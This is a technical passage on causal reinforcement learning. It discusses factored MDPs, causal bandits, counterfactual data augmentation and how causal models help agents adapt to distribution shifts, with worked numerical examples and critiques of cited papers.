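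Da Costa Cunha and colleagues infer a hidden confounder from the whole trajectory, then estimate an action's advantage. In their own tests, this closed 101% of the gap between a standard agent and one that could see the confounder. The result shows how much the agent gained from information about the hidden variable, and it did not require a graph more detailed than the template.

Credit averaged over many episodes can be correct even if the SCM is wrong about individual episodes. Averages are not enough to determine whether a treatment caused a particular patient's recovery, because the answer can depend on which of the SCMs that fit the data is true.

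## Splitting the transition model into local mechanisms

A causal graph shows which variables influence which, so an agent can replace one large transition table with many small ones, which take less data to learn. This third claimed advantage does not depend on confounding or on counterfactual questions.

### One table for each variable

*Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2025) describes a classic test problem in which an administrator looks after a network of computers. Each computer is either working or failed, and is more likely to fail if a computer connected to it has failed. Suppose ten computers form a ring and the administrator has four actions. The next state of each computer then depends on its own current state, the states of its two neighbours, and the action.

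The network has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states, which makes 4,096 combinations of state and action. For each combination, a full transition table contains the probabilities of 1,024 next states. One of these follows from the others because they sum to 1, so the table has

4,096 × 1,023 = 4,190,208

free parameters. The graph turns the same distribution into a product with one factor per computer:

P(s′ | s, a) = P(s′₁ | pa₁) × P(s′₂ | pa₂) × … × P(s′₁₀ | pa₁₀),

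where s′ᵢ is the next state of computer i and paᵢ stands for the values of its parents, including the action. Each factor is a table with 2³ × 4 = 32 rows and one free probability per row, so ten of them have 320 parameters. An MDP whose transitions split up in this way is a factored MDP.

The reduction comes from two assumptions. The first is that the computers fail independently of one another given the current state and action, which alone would reduce the count to 10 × 4,096 = 40,960. The second is that each computer has only three computers among its parents, which reduces the count by a further factor of 128.

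The small tables take less data to learn because each recorded transition adds an observation to one row of each of the ten. To see each row 100 times, an agent needs at least 409,600 transitions for the full table, but only about 3,200 for the small ones if the data cover their rows evenly. The factored model can also predict what follows a state that never occurred, such as the failure of all ten computers, if the data include failed computers with two failed neighbours.

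### When a factored MDP is also a causal graph

That calculation doesn't involve interventions, so the product formula could be just a compact way to store frequencies. Researchers used factored MDPs for years without calling them causal. *Exploiting Causal Graph Priors with Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning* (Mutti, De Santi and colleagues, 2023) shows that a causal graph over the variables of an MDP yields a factored MDP if there is no confounding and every arrow runs from one time step to the next. Under the same conditions, one can usually recover the causal graph from the factored MDP, because time order fixes the direction of every arrow and no hidden variable can create a misleading one. If all combinations of values occur, the smallest set of variables that suffices to predict s′ᵢ is its set of direct causes.

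The arrows in a factored model may not be causal if the log omits a relevant variable. Suppose the administrator's log includes the office lights but not the network load, which is heavier during office hours and makes computers more likely to fail. The lights then help to predict failures, so the model might include an arrow from the lights to the computers. Its predictions would be good, but switching off the lights would not prevent failures.

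Time order does not fix the direction of arrows between variables in the same time step. Both directions can fit the same records but give different predictions for an intervention. Suppose an hourly log records whether a computer's fan has stopped and whether the computer is overheating. Forcing the fan to keep running prevents overheating only if the stopped fan causes the overheating, rather than the reverse.

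A planner that chooses only among recorded actions gets the same transition probabilities from both graphs, and therefore the same plan. The direction of the arrow matters once the planner considers a new action, such as fitting an external fan. Reading the factors as causal mechanisms, and not only as a compression, adds the claim that one factor can be replaced without changing the others. This claim lets the planner predict the effects of interventions on state variables that no recorded action set directly. It is also the reason to expect most mechanisms to stay the same when one changes.

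### Regret when the graph is known

Osband and Van Roy (2014), in *Near-optimal Reinforcement Learning in Factored MDPs*, worked out how much a known graph helps an agent that explores. They start from the fact that any algorithm designed to work on every MDP has regret of at least the order of √(SAT) on some MDP, where S is the number of states, A the number of actions and T the number of time steps. S doubles with each additional yes-or-no variable, so this worst-case regret quickly becomes too large to be practical.

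One of their two algorithms uses posterior sampling. Before each episode, the agent draws a complete model at random from its current beliefs, then follows the best policy for that model and updates its beliefs with the results. The graph enters through the beliefs, which concern the small tables instead of the full one. In a symmetric problem, where the reward is also a sum of parts with equally few parents, the expected regret is at most

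15nH √(JKT log(2nJT)).

Here n is the number of state variables, H is the number of steps in an episode, K is the number of values each variable can take, and J is the number of value combinations the parents of one variable can take. In the ring, n = 10, K = 2 and J = 32. Going from ten computers to thirty roughly triples this bound but multiplies √(SAT) by 1,024. But for the ring of ten, the constants are too large for the two formulas to establish any advantage.

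Chen, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Factored MDPs with Application to Constrained RL*, tightened the result. Up to logarithmic factors, their algorithm has a regret of at most the order of

√(J_R T) + √(nHJT),

where J_R is the number of combinations of values that the parents of one part of the reward can take. The second term, which covers transitions, is comparable with √(HSAT), the best rate for MDPs without known structure. In the ring, nJ = 320 and SA = 4,096, so the factored rate is lower by a factor of about 3.6. With thirty computers it is lower by a factor of about 2,100.

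For ten computers, this gain is much smaller than the drop from four million parameters to 320 suggests. A general learner has to estimate only the average value of the next state for each of the 4,096 combinations of state and action, which takes far less data than estimating all four million probabilities well.

*Towards Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Factored Markov Decision Processes* (2020), written at about the same time, has a transition term of n√(HJT), a factor of √n larger than Chen and colleagues' term. Chen and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can do better than √(J_R T) + √(HJT) in the symmetric case. Their own transition term exceeds the one in this lower bound by another factor of √n, about 3.2 for the ring.

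The method also applies to agents with limited budgets, such as a robot that must stop when its battery is empty. With two budgets of 100 levels each, treating every combination of levels as a new state multiplies the number of states by 10,000 and a general regret bound by 100. But the amount an action uses does not depend on how much budget remains, and the agent does not have to learn how to subtract it. A bound that uses this structure grows by a factor of only about √2, ignoring logarithmic factors.

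### Causal bandits

A factored MDP saves little if the number of actions is enormous. An agent that can set twenty switches has over a million actions, and trying each one separately would take too long. A graph can help by letting the agent learn about other actions from the result of one.

The simplest case is a bandit problem, in which each episode is a single decision. *Causal Bandits* (Lattimore, Lattimore and Reid, 2016) gives the example of a farmer whose crop depends on temperature, a soil nutrient and moisture. Each season the farmer can control at most one of the three, and the weather sets the others. After T seasons the farmer has to name the best intervention. The measure of success is simple regret, the difference in expected reward between the best intervention and the one named.

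In this example, the three variables do not influence each other, and no hidden variable affects both them and the crop. Setting the soil to wet therefore has the same average result as finding it wet, so a season without any intervention provides information about all three variables. The algorithm observes for half of its rounds and uses the rest for interventions whose values rarely occur naturally.

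With N yes-or-no variables, the simple regret is of the order of √(m/T), up to a logarithmic factor, compared with √(N/T) for methods that ignore the graph. The number m measures how unbalanced the variables are, and is the smallest number τ, starting from 2, for which at most τ variables have a value whose natural probability is below 1/τ. If there are 50 variables and each behaves like a fair coin, m is 2, and the agent needs about 25 times fewer rounds for the same guarantee. If four of the variables almost never change, m is 4. If none ever changes without an intervention, m is 50 and observation doesn't help. Lattimore and colleagues prove that no method can improve on √(m/T) by more than the logarithmic factor.

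For other graphs, the agent can reuse data by reweighting. Suppose it chooses its actions at random from some fixed mixture. If the parents of the reward take the values z in a round, that round counts towards the estimate for action a with weight P(z | a) / Q(z), where Q(z) is the probability of z under the mixture. Every round can then contribute to the estimate for every action, whichever action the agent took. However, the agent must already know P(z | a) for all actions, which a graph alone does not supply.

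Knowing the graph can also change which actions are worth considering. *Causal Machine Learning* describes a result by Lee and others that agents which always intervene on several variables at once can end up with suboptimal policies, however many trials they run. For example, let U be a hidden fair coin, let X equal U unless the agent sets it, and let the reward be 1 when X equals U and 0 otherwise. Leaving X alone always gives a reward of 1, while setting X to either value gives 1/2 on average.

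### Many interventions that act through a few variables

Lu, Meisami and Tewari (2021), in *Causal Markov Decision Processes*, extend this idea to several steps. One of their examples is a marketer who can vary the product, wording, timing and purpose of an email. These choices affect purchases only through a few key variables, such as the customer's interest and opinion of the price. If z stands for the values of the key variables, then

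P(s′ | s, a) = Σ P(z | s, a) P(s′ | s, z),

where the sum is over z. The agent has to learn P(s′ | s, z), which does not mention the action. Whatever it learns from one email about interested customers then applies to every other email that arouses interest.

The regret of their algorithm is at most the order of

HS√(ZT),

again up to logarithmic factors. H is the number of steps per episode, S is the number of states, T is the total number of steps, and Z is the number of combinations of values of the key variables, which are the direct causes of the reward and next state. The number of actions, A, does not appear. UCBVI, the standard algorithm that they adapt, has a bound of H√(SAT) in its comparable version.

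The regret bound for Lu and colleagues' causal algorithm grows with S, while the standard bound grows with √S, so the causal bound is lower only if SZ is less than A. This condition is stricter than theirs, since they conclude that their algorithm is better whenever Z is no larger than A. With 20 customer states, three yes-or-no key variables and ten email features with four options each, SZ is 160 and A is over a million, so the causal bound is much lower. With three features there are only 64 possible emails, and the standard bound is lower. The causal algorithm may still do better in practice. In a simulation with eight states, eight combinations of the key variables and at most 64 interventions, it had clearly lower regret than UCBVI, even though the bounds give it no advantage there.

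Unlike the standard algorithm, the causal algorithm starts with P(z | s, a), which is about 147 million probabilities in the marketing example with ten features. Some of its advantage in that comparison therefore comes from being given half of the transition model.

If the state is a list of variables as well, both kinds of structure can help. The regret bound for the combined method is of the order of

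H Σ √(SᵢS[Iᵢ]ZT),

where the sum is over the state variables, Sᵢ is the number of values of variable i, and S[Iᵢ] is the number of combinations of values of its parents among the state variables. In the simulations, raising the number of interventions increased the regret of the two methods without causal knowledge, but hardly affected the two that had it. Adding state variables greatly increased the regret of the causal method that did not factor the state, and had little effect on the factored methods.

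Neither approach replaces the other. A factored MDP is useful when each action, such as restarting one computer, has a local effect. A change of diet affects most of the body at once, so splitting the state by organ does not reduce the number of diets to test. However, a few measurable substances in the blood might carry most of the effect.

### Leaving out irrelevant variables

A graph can also show which variables an agent may ignore. The agent can keep only the parents of the reward, the parents of those variables at the previous step, and so on until the set stops growing. If k denotes the values of these variables, the reward and the next value of k depend only on the current k and the action. Every term in the Bellman equation for the optimal values is then a function of k and the action, so an agent that sees only k can do as well as one that sees everything. This is an exact form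 of state abstraction, which replaces a state with a simpler description.

In the administrator's case, suppose the log records the network load and whether the lights are on in each of five offices. The lights have no causal path to the computers, so the agent can drop them from the model, which reduces the number of states by a factor of 32. It can also drop variables that it influences but that influence nothing further, such as a counter of past restarts. If the log omits the load, however, dropping the lights discards information about it. Removing variables this way therefore requires full observation, or a belief state in place of the missing variables.

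Learned models do not automatically ignore such variables, so some methods learn a sparse graph (one with few arrows). Proponents argue that a model which predicts each variable from all the others picks up accidental correlations and generalises badly. Pandaram, Hollenstein and colleagues (2025) review several of these methods in *Dynamic Sparsity*. They object that the supporting tests often used purpose-built environments, for example with objects that cannot move, which guarantees that there is something irrelevant to remove.

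### Recombining recorded transitions

If two parts of a system evolve independently, an agent can make a new transition by combining one part from one recorded transition with the other part from another. Pitis, Creager and Garg (2020) call this method CoDA in *Counterfactual Data Augmentation using Locally Factored Dynamics*. In the hockey example, the goalie's health changes independently of the player's position, so an agent can combine a recorded shot with a goalie from a different attack. The agent gets the correct next state for the combination without a model of the physics. It has to recalculate the reward, which depends on both parts.

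If each transition has two independent parts, recombining the parts of a thousand transitions gives a million combinations. Training on them teaches a general-purpose neural network that the parts can occur together in any combination, which it would otherwise have to discover from the original data. The combinations add no information about either part on its own, since each still has only a thousand examples.

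Most systems have parts that interact at least sometimes. Any two billiard balls can collide, for example, so a graph that is always correct must connect every ball to every other. But at most moments most balls are far apart, so CoDA uses local graphs that depend on the current state. It swaps parts between two recorded transitions only if the parts are independent in both, and keeps the result only if they are still independent in the new combination. This second check rejects combinations that would put two balls in the same place.

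One test used a version of Pong in which the agent learned from a fixed dataset. The state had three parts, the two paddles and the ball, and a neural network used the same data to learn when these parts were independent. The table gives average success rates in percent. The last two columns are for datasets with one artificial transition added for each real one.

| Real transitions | Real data only | With transitions from a learned model | With recombined transitions |
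|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | 13.2 | 18.5 | 43.8 |
| 50,000 | 22.8 | 36.6 | 66.6 |
| 100,000 | 63.0 | 66.4 | 77.8 |
| 250,000 | 78.2 | 77.9 | 85.0 |

On the smaller datasets, recombination helped at least as much as doubling the real data. The last two columns use the same amount of artificial data, so quantity does not explain the difference between them. Recombined transitions avoid a model's prediction errors, which explains part of the difference. In a separate task with bouncing objects, the network that identified independent parts was useful for recombination but gave poor results when it generated transitions itself. The true local graphs worked better than the learned ones in that task.

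Pitis, Creager and colleagues (2022), in *MoCoDA*, went back to learned models but restricted each prediction to the variables in the local graph. This works when parts share some of their parents, which CoDA cannot handle. They also compare how much data the models need. The bound for a full model grows with S²A. The bound for a model with k mechanisms in each of L regions, where every region has its own graph, grows with

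Lk²(S²A/L²)^(1/k).

The root makes this far smaller when L is small. The paper argues that the saving survives even if all possible graphs occur, but its count of k × 2ᵏ graphs is actually the number of possible parent sets, 2ᵏ for each of k variables. The number of graphs is 2 to the power k², which for ten variables is about 10³⁰ instead of 10,240. The saving is therefore large only if just a few patterns of interaction occur in practice.

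### Factored and unfactored models on the same data

The 2022 experiments also compared three models trained on the same 35,000 transitions. In the task, a point moves around a square. Its horizontal and vertical movements are independent in three quarters of the square, but in the remaining quarter each part of the action affects both coordinates. The table gives the models' mean squared prediction errors, multiplied by 100.

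| Model | States like the training data | Recombined states | Random states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfactored | 0.14 | 0.95 | 4.40 |
| Coordinates independent everywhere | 0.36 | 0.41 | 3.17 |
| Correct local graphs | 0.23 | 0.33 | 2.03 |

The unfactored model was the most accurate on familiar states and the least accurate on unfamiliar ones. The model in the middle row beat it on unfamiliar states even though its graph is wrong in a quarter of the square. Much of the benefit on those states came from having fewer inputs, and the correct graph added a smaller amount.

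In a harder task, a simulated robot had to sweep two boxes to the same side of a table after training on data in which it had only moved one. One learning algorithm succeeded 84% of the time with artificial data from the factored model, 26% with data from an unfactored model, and less than 1% with the recorded data alone. A second algorithm succeeded 65%, 15% and 2% of the time, respectively. The method for choosing starting states was the same for both models, so this is good evidence that the structure improves policies as well as predictions. However, the researchers supplied the local graphs, and there were only three runs per result.

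Later experiments have mostly had similar results. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning in Discrete-Action Non-Markovian Reward Decision Processes* (2025) studies rewards that depend on earlier events, which a small automaton tracks. The standard R-Max algorithm learns the environment's transitions separately for each state of the automaton, while the factored QR-Max learns them once. Over 15 test configurations, QR-Max needed about a tenth as many steps to find an optimal policy. When both algorithms knew the automaton in advance, QR-Max was only 1.5 to 2 times as fast, so the benefit of factoring depended heavily on whether the agent also had to learn the automaton.

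In simulated control tasks, *Learning Causal Structure Distributions for Robust Planning* (2025) found that a model with a learned causal graph beat larger models early in training, when data were scarce, and did at least as well later. *Causal Process Models* (2025) reported that, in a physics simulation, sparse graphs that change over time gave better predictions and task performance than baselines, many of which connect everything to everything. In both cases the rival models also differ in other ways, so the comparisons do not isolate the effect of the graph.

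Schnitzer and colleagues study robust planning, where the agent must guarantee a level of performance despite limited data. A guarantee for the whole model requires every estimated distribution to be within its margin of error simultaneously. In the ring of computers, the full model has 4,096 distributions, while the factored model has 320 distributions over only two outcomes each. Schnitzer and colleagues report that the factored structure improved the sample efficiency of robust learning by orders of magnitude.

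### Dense and approximate graphs

All of these savings require a sparse graph. If each of the ten computers depended on nine of the ten instead of three, the factored model would have 20,480 parameters, still half as many as if each depended on all ten.

Pandaram and colleagues checked how sparse the true graphs are in eight standard simulated robot tasks. They calculated how much each variable at the next step changes in response to a tiny change in each current variable, and counted the pairs for which the response was zero in every recorded state. Four tasks had no such pairs, and in the other four the share was between 5% and 19%. Every part of the action influenced every state variable in all eight tasks. A single response above 10⁻¹² counted as an arrow, so some of the arrows may be too weak to matter. Individual states had many more zeros, especially when the robot was not touching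 anything, which supports using local graphs.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) likewise says that exact factorisation is rare in practice. An alternative is to ignore weak influences. *Overcoming the Curse of Dimensionality in Reinforcement Learning Through Approximate Factorization* (2024) presents methods in which the agent samples combinations of a few variables at a time instead of complete states. The agent needs less data, but its solution is only approximate.

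Ignoring a weak influence can make a model more accurate when data are limited. Suppose a computer fails with probability 0.51 or 0.49, depending on some weak influence. A model that ignores the influence has a bias of 0.01, but it can pool the data from both cases, which halves the variance of its estimate. With n observations per case, its mean squared error is 0.0001 + 0.125/n, compared with 0.25/n for a model that includes the influence. The simpler model is therefore more accurate until there are about 1,250 observations of each case.

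*Factorized Spectral Representations for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds a similar trade-off for continuous variables when the state is factored from the action. The exponent in its error bound is the larger of the state and action dimensions instead of their sum, so fewer samples suffice. The paper notes that this does not prove that an unfactored learner needs more. If the true transitions do not factor, some error remains no matter how much data there is.

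### Values, planning and images

A value function may not be compact even when the transition model is. Suppose the administrator earns a reward whenever computer 1 is working. Its state one step ahead depends on three computers, two steps ahead on five, and five steps ahead on all ten. The long-run value therefore depends on the whole ring, even though each mechanism and the reward are local. The value function splits into separate parts only in special cases, such as when the computers form groups that never interact, each with its own action and reward. For this reason, *MoCoDA* trains the policy on generated transitions instead of relying on a value function to generalise by itself.

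Planning can stay hard for the same reason. Osband and Van Roy warn that finding the best policy for a factored MDP may take exponential time even when the model is small, although good approximate methods exist for many cases. Chen and colleagues' algorithm calculates a value for every state before each episode, which means over a billion values for thirty computers. In their problem with two budgets, the planner must still consider all 10,000 combinations of levels. Their regret bounds cover only the amount of data an agent needs, not the computation.

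Robust planning also has to account for how the probabilities of joint outcomes depend on each other. Suppose one computer fails with a probability between 0.2 and 0.6 and another, independently, with a probability between 0.1 and 0.3. The chance that both fail is at most 0.18, which requires the values 0.6 and 0.3. The chance that only the first fails is then 0.42. A planner that keeps a separate interval for each joint outcome is too cautious because it allows combinations that no pair of failure probabilities could produce. Checking every combination of the computers' lowest and highest failure probabilities gives the exact worst case, but with ten computers there are 1,024 combinations for every state and action. Schnitzer and colleagues instead use linear constraints that exclude most of the impossible combinations and make the search much faster.

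Finally, the agent needs variables to put in the graph. CoDA and *MoCoDA* both start from states already divided into objects, and Pandaram and colleagues analysed the simulator's internal variables, not camera images. A pixel is a poor causal variable because it may show the ball in one frame and a paddle in the next.

Compressing the image into a short list of numbers does not solve this by itself. Suppose two objects have velocities u and v, and at each step the first loses half its velocity while the second keeps its own: u′ = u/2 and v′ = v. A network might instead encode the sum p = u + v and the difference q = u − v. Then p′ = (3p − q)/4 and q′ = (3q − p)/4. Both encodings allow exact prediction, but the graph for the first has two arrows and the graph for the second has four.

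## Which mechanisms survive a change of policy or environment

Local mechanisms reduce the data an agent needs, even in an environment that never changes. They reduce it further if the agent can keep most of them when something does change. Causal models allow this by assuming modularity, which means that replacing one mechanism leaves the others unchanged. The truncated product formula already relies on this assumption.

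### A new policy replaces one factor

A policy, as defined earlier, replaces only the mechanism for the action, so an agent can reuse the reward and transition mechanisms for every policy it considers. Ordinary model-based methods rely on this when they fit P and R once and then compare many policies.

The reuse is safe for mechanisms but not for every conditional probability. The hockey coach's recorded scoring rate of 1/2 depends partly on who chooses to shoot. If injured players started taking half of their close-range chances, only two thirds of the shots would come from healthy players, and the recorded rate would fall to 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3. The scoring rule would not change, nor would the scoring rate of 1/4 when players are ordered to shoot.

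### A new environment replaces other factors

A distribution shift is a change in the probabilities that describe an environment. Modularity suggests treating it as an intervention on one of the environment's own factors. Suppose better medical care raises the goalie's chance of being healthy from 1/2 to 9/10. A healthy player close to the goal then scores with probability 1/10 instead of 1/2. The scoring rate under the coach's order falls from 1/4 to 1/20, and the value of the coach's instruction to shoot half the time falls from 1/6 to 1/30. With a causal model, we can compute all three results by updating one number, P(GH = 1).

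A reward model without goalie health stores the scoring rate itself and has to learn the new rate from new shots. If it averages over 1,000 old shots with 500 goals and 100 new ones with 10 goals, its estimate is still 0.46. If the player could instead draw a penalty, which leads to a goal with probability 0.2, an agent that used this average would take about 3,000 more shots before switching to drawing penalties.

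Part of this advantage comes from telling the agent what has changed. If the agent has to discover the change from its own shots, the graph doesn't help here, because each close-range shot by a healthy player provides one observation of the goalie's health and one of the scoring rate. A reward model that discards its old data would learn just as fast. The causal model does better if the agent can learn about goalies from another source, such as a team sheet, or if goalie health affects many predictions. For example, with twenty shooting positions, each with its own scoring rate, the reward model must relearn twenty numbers, while the causal model must still relearn only one.

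The arrows also have to point the right way. In the earlier example of illness and visits to the doctor, suppose an epidemic raises the share of ill people from 10% to 30%:

| Graph | Probability | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illness → visit | Ill | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| | Visit, if ill | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| | Visit, if healthy | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Visit → illness | Visit | 0.17 | 0.31 |
| | Ill, if visiting | 0.47 | 0.77 |
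| | Ill, if not visiting | 0.02 | 0.09 |

The correct graph needs one new number and the reversed graph needs three. *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models* (2020) examines such two-variable models and finds that the causal one adapts many times faster when the intervention is on the cause. If people's visiting habits changed instead, two of the correct graph's three numbers would change, so its advantage would be smaller.

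### Planning when the shift is unknown

*Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2026) considers an agent that knows the original environment but not how it has changed, such as a delivery rover that moves to a place with different friction and visibility. A causal POMDP is a POMDP whose state is a list of variables in a causal graph. A shift σ is an intervention that randomly remaps the values of one or more variables. For example, if half of goalies are healthy, a shift that turns 80% of the unhealthy ones healthy and leaves the rest alone raises the probability that a goalie is healthy to 1/2 + 1/2 × 4/5 = 9/10.

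If the agent knows σ, it changes the affected mechanisms and solves an ordinary POMDP. Otherwise it keeps a joint belief b(s, σ) over the state and the shift. After action a and observation o′, the new belief is proportional to

O(s′, o′) Σ b(s, σ) P(s′ | s, a; σ),

where the sum is over the old states s. O(s′, o′) is 1 if the observation fits the new state and 0 if it does not, and P(s′ | s, a; σ) is the product of the local mechanisms as modified by σ.

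Suppose each attack brings a new goalie, and a healthy player close to the goal gives equal odds to the old conditions and the new ones. The joint belief is then:

| | Old conditions | New conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Unhealthy goalie | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Healthy goalie | 0.25 | 0.45 |

After a missed shot, the player can rule out the first row and be certain that this goalie is healthy. The probability of the new conditions rises to 0.45/0.70 = 0.64. The next goalie may still be unhealthy, so a shot in the next attack scores with probability 0.36 × 0.5 + 0.64 × 0.1 = 0.24, which is still better than the 0.2 from a penalty.

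Let w be the probability of the new conditions. For a single attack, shooting is worth 0.5 − 0.4w and drawing a penalty is worth 0.2, so shooting is better only when w is below 0.75. After two misses w is 0.76, so the player should switch to drawing penalties, unless enough attacks remain to justify another shot for the information it gives about the conditions.

The main theorem generalises this picture. A plan for n steps lists an action for every sequence of observations, and it has a fixed expected return α(s, σ) for each combination of state and shift. If the agent is uncertain, the plan's value is the average of α weighted by the belief, which is a linear function of b. The agent picks the best of finitely many plans, so

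Vₙ(b) = max over i of Σ ∫ αᵢ(s, σ) b(s, σ) dσ,

with the sum over states. A maximum of finitely many linear functions is piecewise linear and convex. The proof constructs the functions αᵢ one step at a time, starting from the immediate rewards.

Standard exact algorithms for POMDPs need a value function of this shape, so they still apply in principle. The result makes sense if one treats an unknown but constant shift as one more hidden state variable. It requires a probability for each shift, and Ceriscioli and Mohan point out that more general kinds of ambiguity about transitions can destroy this shape.

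Planning can also still require a lot of computation. If each of ten mechanisms has three possible versions, there are 59,049 combinations to consider. There are only 21 if at most one mechanism has changed, so modularity helps most when few mechanisms change at once. The paper is theoretical and doesn't test a planner.

Even with the graph, the agent may not be able to tell which mechanism has changed. If smaller nets meant that only one shot in five beat an unhealthy goalie, a healthy player's scoring rate would also be 1/2 × 1/5 = 1/10. The agent could tell the two explanations apart from two shots at the same goalie. Once the first shot has scored, the second is certain to score if the goalies have changed, but has only a 1/5 chance if the nets have.

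### Learning what many environments share

An agent might instead prepare for shifts by training in several environments and keeping what they have in common. *Provably Efficient Causal Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Systematic Generalization* (Mutti, De Santi and colleagues, 2022) analyses an infinite collection of MDPs with the same state variables and actions but different transitions. The agent experiments in M of them without rewards, then has to plan for any reward function in any member of the collection, with no further interaction. The paper calls this systematic generalisation.

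The method tests which current variables predict which next ones in each training environment, and keeps only the arrows that appear in all of them. It then estimates a shared transition model for that graph from the pooled data. The guarantee requires four main assumptions:

- Sparseness: each variable has at most Z parents in the shared graph.
- Sufficiency: the shared model's transition probabilities differ from those of any environment by at most λ in total.
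- Diversity: an arrow that all the training environments share is also present in every other environment.
- Evenness: the factors specific to single environments average out over the training set.

The agent must also be able to start a training environment in any state it likes. With enough samples, the policy then falls short of the best one by at most any chosen ε plus

2λH³dn^(2Z+1),

where H is the number of steps, d the number of state variables and n the number of values each can take. The number of samples grows polynomially with H and d, but exponentially with Z.

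The extra term reflects a real limit, since two environments can require different actions and an agent that has seen neither cannot tell them apart. But the formula is very loose. With ten steps, ten yes-or-no variables and three parents per variable, the term comes to 2,560,000λ. The total reward cannot exceed 10, so the guarantee holds trivially unless λ is below about four in a million.

Mutti and colleagues tested the method on simulated people whose diet, sleep, study, exercise and caffeine intake affect their weight and academic performance. With three people for training, it recovered the shared graph and approximated the best achievable value for a new person with little error. The transition model's error levelled off at 0.05 because the three people did not quite satisfy evenness. Mutti and colleagues call a link causal only if everyone shares it. Caffeine changes the weight of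 some of these people, so it is a cause for them under the usual definition, but the method omits that link by design.

### Experiments with shifted environments

Caron, Mavroudis and Hicks (2025), in *Towards Causal Model-Based Policy Optimization*, test a learned graph on a problem with two state variables, X and Z. The action changes X, the reward is 0.1 − 0.1X² plus noise, and Z is a noisy copy of X that doesn't affect the reward. They motivate the problem with a lever that opens a door and a light that shows whether the door is open. Their method, C-MBPO, learns the graph and the mechanisms from experience and trains a policy on simulated transitions. They compare it with the model-free algorithm SAC and with MBPO, which trains SAC on transitions from an ordinary learned model.

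Training lasted 100 episodes of 200 steps, so the highest possible average return was about 20. In the original environment, the returns were 18.61 for SAC, 18.64 for MBPO and 19.06 for C-MBPO. With Z fixed at 0, as if the light had broken, they were 17.64, 16.96 and 19.05. With the light reversed, so that Z became a noisy copy of −X, SAC's return fell to 9.61 and MBPO's to 1.30. MBPO did worse than SAC because both its policy and its reward model relied on the light.

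The test isolates one kind of shift, a change to a variable that the agent could safely ignore. A correct causal model still simulates a working light, so a policy network that receives both variables could learn to use either. The protection comes from recognising that Z is irrelevant, so an ordinary agent without Z among its inputs would have it too. No graph could have protected C-MBPO from an unannounced change in how the lever moves the door.

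In a larger study, *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations*, Ghosh, Paleja and Campbell (2026) separate the effect of the graph from that of the data. They trained 1,240 models on three tasks in which several agents have to coordinate, such as passing each other in a narrow corridor. They replaced a fraction of each expert's actions with random ones. One type of model weighted its inputs according to a graph learned from the data, and another had no graph.

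More randomness gave more accurate graphs and better predictions under an adversarial policy, with errors falling by up to two orders of magnitude. But at any fixed level of randomness, graph accuracy had no detectable link with prediction accuracy. When the agents saw the whole state, the model without a graph did as well as the model with one. Modularity predicts this for a change of policy, because the transition mechanism stays the same and a model needs only enough varied data to learn it.

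The graph helped when the agents saw only part of the state and when the layout changed, but a deliberately corrupted graph was worse than none. According to the paper's error bound, the amount of data needed grows with 1/σⁿ, where σ here is the fraction of actions that are random and n is the number of agents. If a quarter of the actions are random, going from two agents to four multiplies the data needed by 16.

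In *Transferable Delay-Aware Reinforcement Learning via Implicit Causal Graph Modeling*, Zhao, Shi and colleagues (2026) report that their CausalDreamer lost much less performance than rival methods when simulated control tasks had random delays. It also usually did better on a new task when it reused what it had learned than when it started from scratch. The second result is weak evidence that the graph helps, because the tasks differed mainly in their goals and any accurate transition model can be reused with a new reward.

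### Must a robust agent have a causal model?

Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that an agent must learn a causal model of its environment to cope with a large enough set of shifts. The agent makes one decision and is told which shift has occurred, but it cannot retrain. The shifts are local interventions, which change a variable's value by a fixed rule that ignores all other variables, and random mixtures of these. The theorem assumes that the decision does not influence any environment variable that affects the reward, and that no single policy is best under every shift.

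The goalie example shows how behaviour can reveal a mechanism. An observer tells a healthy player close to the goal that the usual goalie will play with probability q, and that a goalie who is certainly healthy will play otherwise. If p is the chance that the usual goalie is unhealthy, a shot scores with probability qp, compared with 0.2 for a penalty. An optimal player who switches from penalties to shots at q = 0.4 must be using p = 0.2/0.4 = 0.5. If forcing the goalie to play the night before moves the switch to q = 0.25, then p has risen to 0.8, and the observer can add an arrow to the causal graph from last night's game to the goalie's health.

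Richens and Everitt repeat this for the causes of each cause. For almost all problems that meet the assumptions, the optimal policies under all these shifts determine the graph and the probabilities of every variable that influences the reward. The exceptions are finely tuned problems, such as one in which a variable changes only the variance of the reward. If the policies fall short of optimal by at most δ, the observer gets an approximate model. This model may lack weak arrows, and its errors grow in proportion to δ when δ is small. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to find good policies under such shifts.

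The first assumption excludes most reinforcement learning, where actions change later states. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) removes this assumption and applies the result to POMDPs and to environments with several agents. The algorithm in a shorter version, *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents* (2025), recovers the mechanisms of all relevant variables except the direct effects of the decision, which matter a great deal for planning.

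In these theorems, "learned a causal model" means that the agent's policies, taken together, contain the same information as the model. The agent need not store a graph or plan with one, and nobody need have supplied one. The theorems therefore do not show that an explicit graph is the best way to make an agent robust. Varied training data might produce the same policies, and in the experiments by Ghosh and colleagues, variety mattered more than the graph when the whole state was visible.

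The conclusion also weakens when the agent must handle fewer shifts. In the door problem, a policy that ignores the light is robust to any fault in the light, and the agent can follow it without knowing how the light works. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that an optimal agent whose objective is immediate reward alone does not need to learn transition probabilities.

The recorded frequencies of illness and doctor's visits are consistent with a causal arrow in either direction. The theorems therefore imply that no training method can use those frequencies alone to find a policy that works under every intervention on either variable. The agent also needs experiments, data from shifted environments or prior knowledge, such as a causal graph supplied in advance.

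### When one change alters several mechanisms

Modularity depends on the choice of variables. Bad ice slows the player's approach to the goal and makes shots less accurate, so in a model that omits the ice, two mechanisms change together. If ice quality is added as a parent of both, only one factor changes, the distribution of ice quality. A causal POMDP can also list the two changes as a single shift, but someone has to anticipate the combination.

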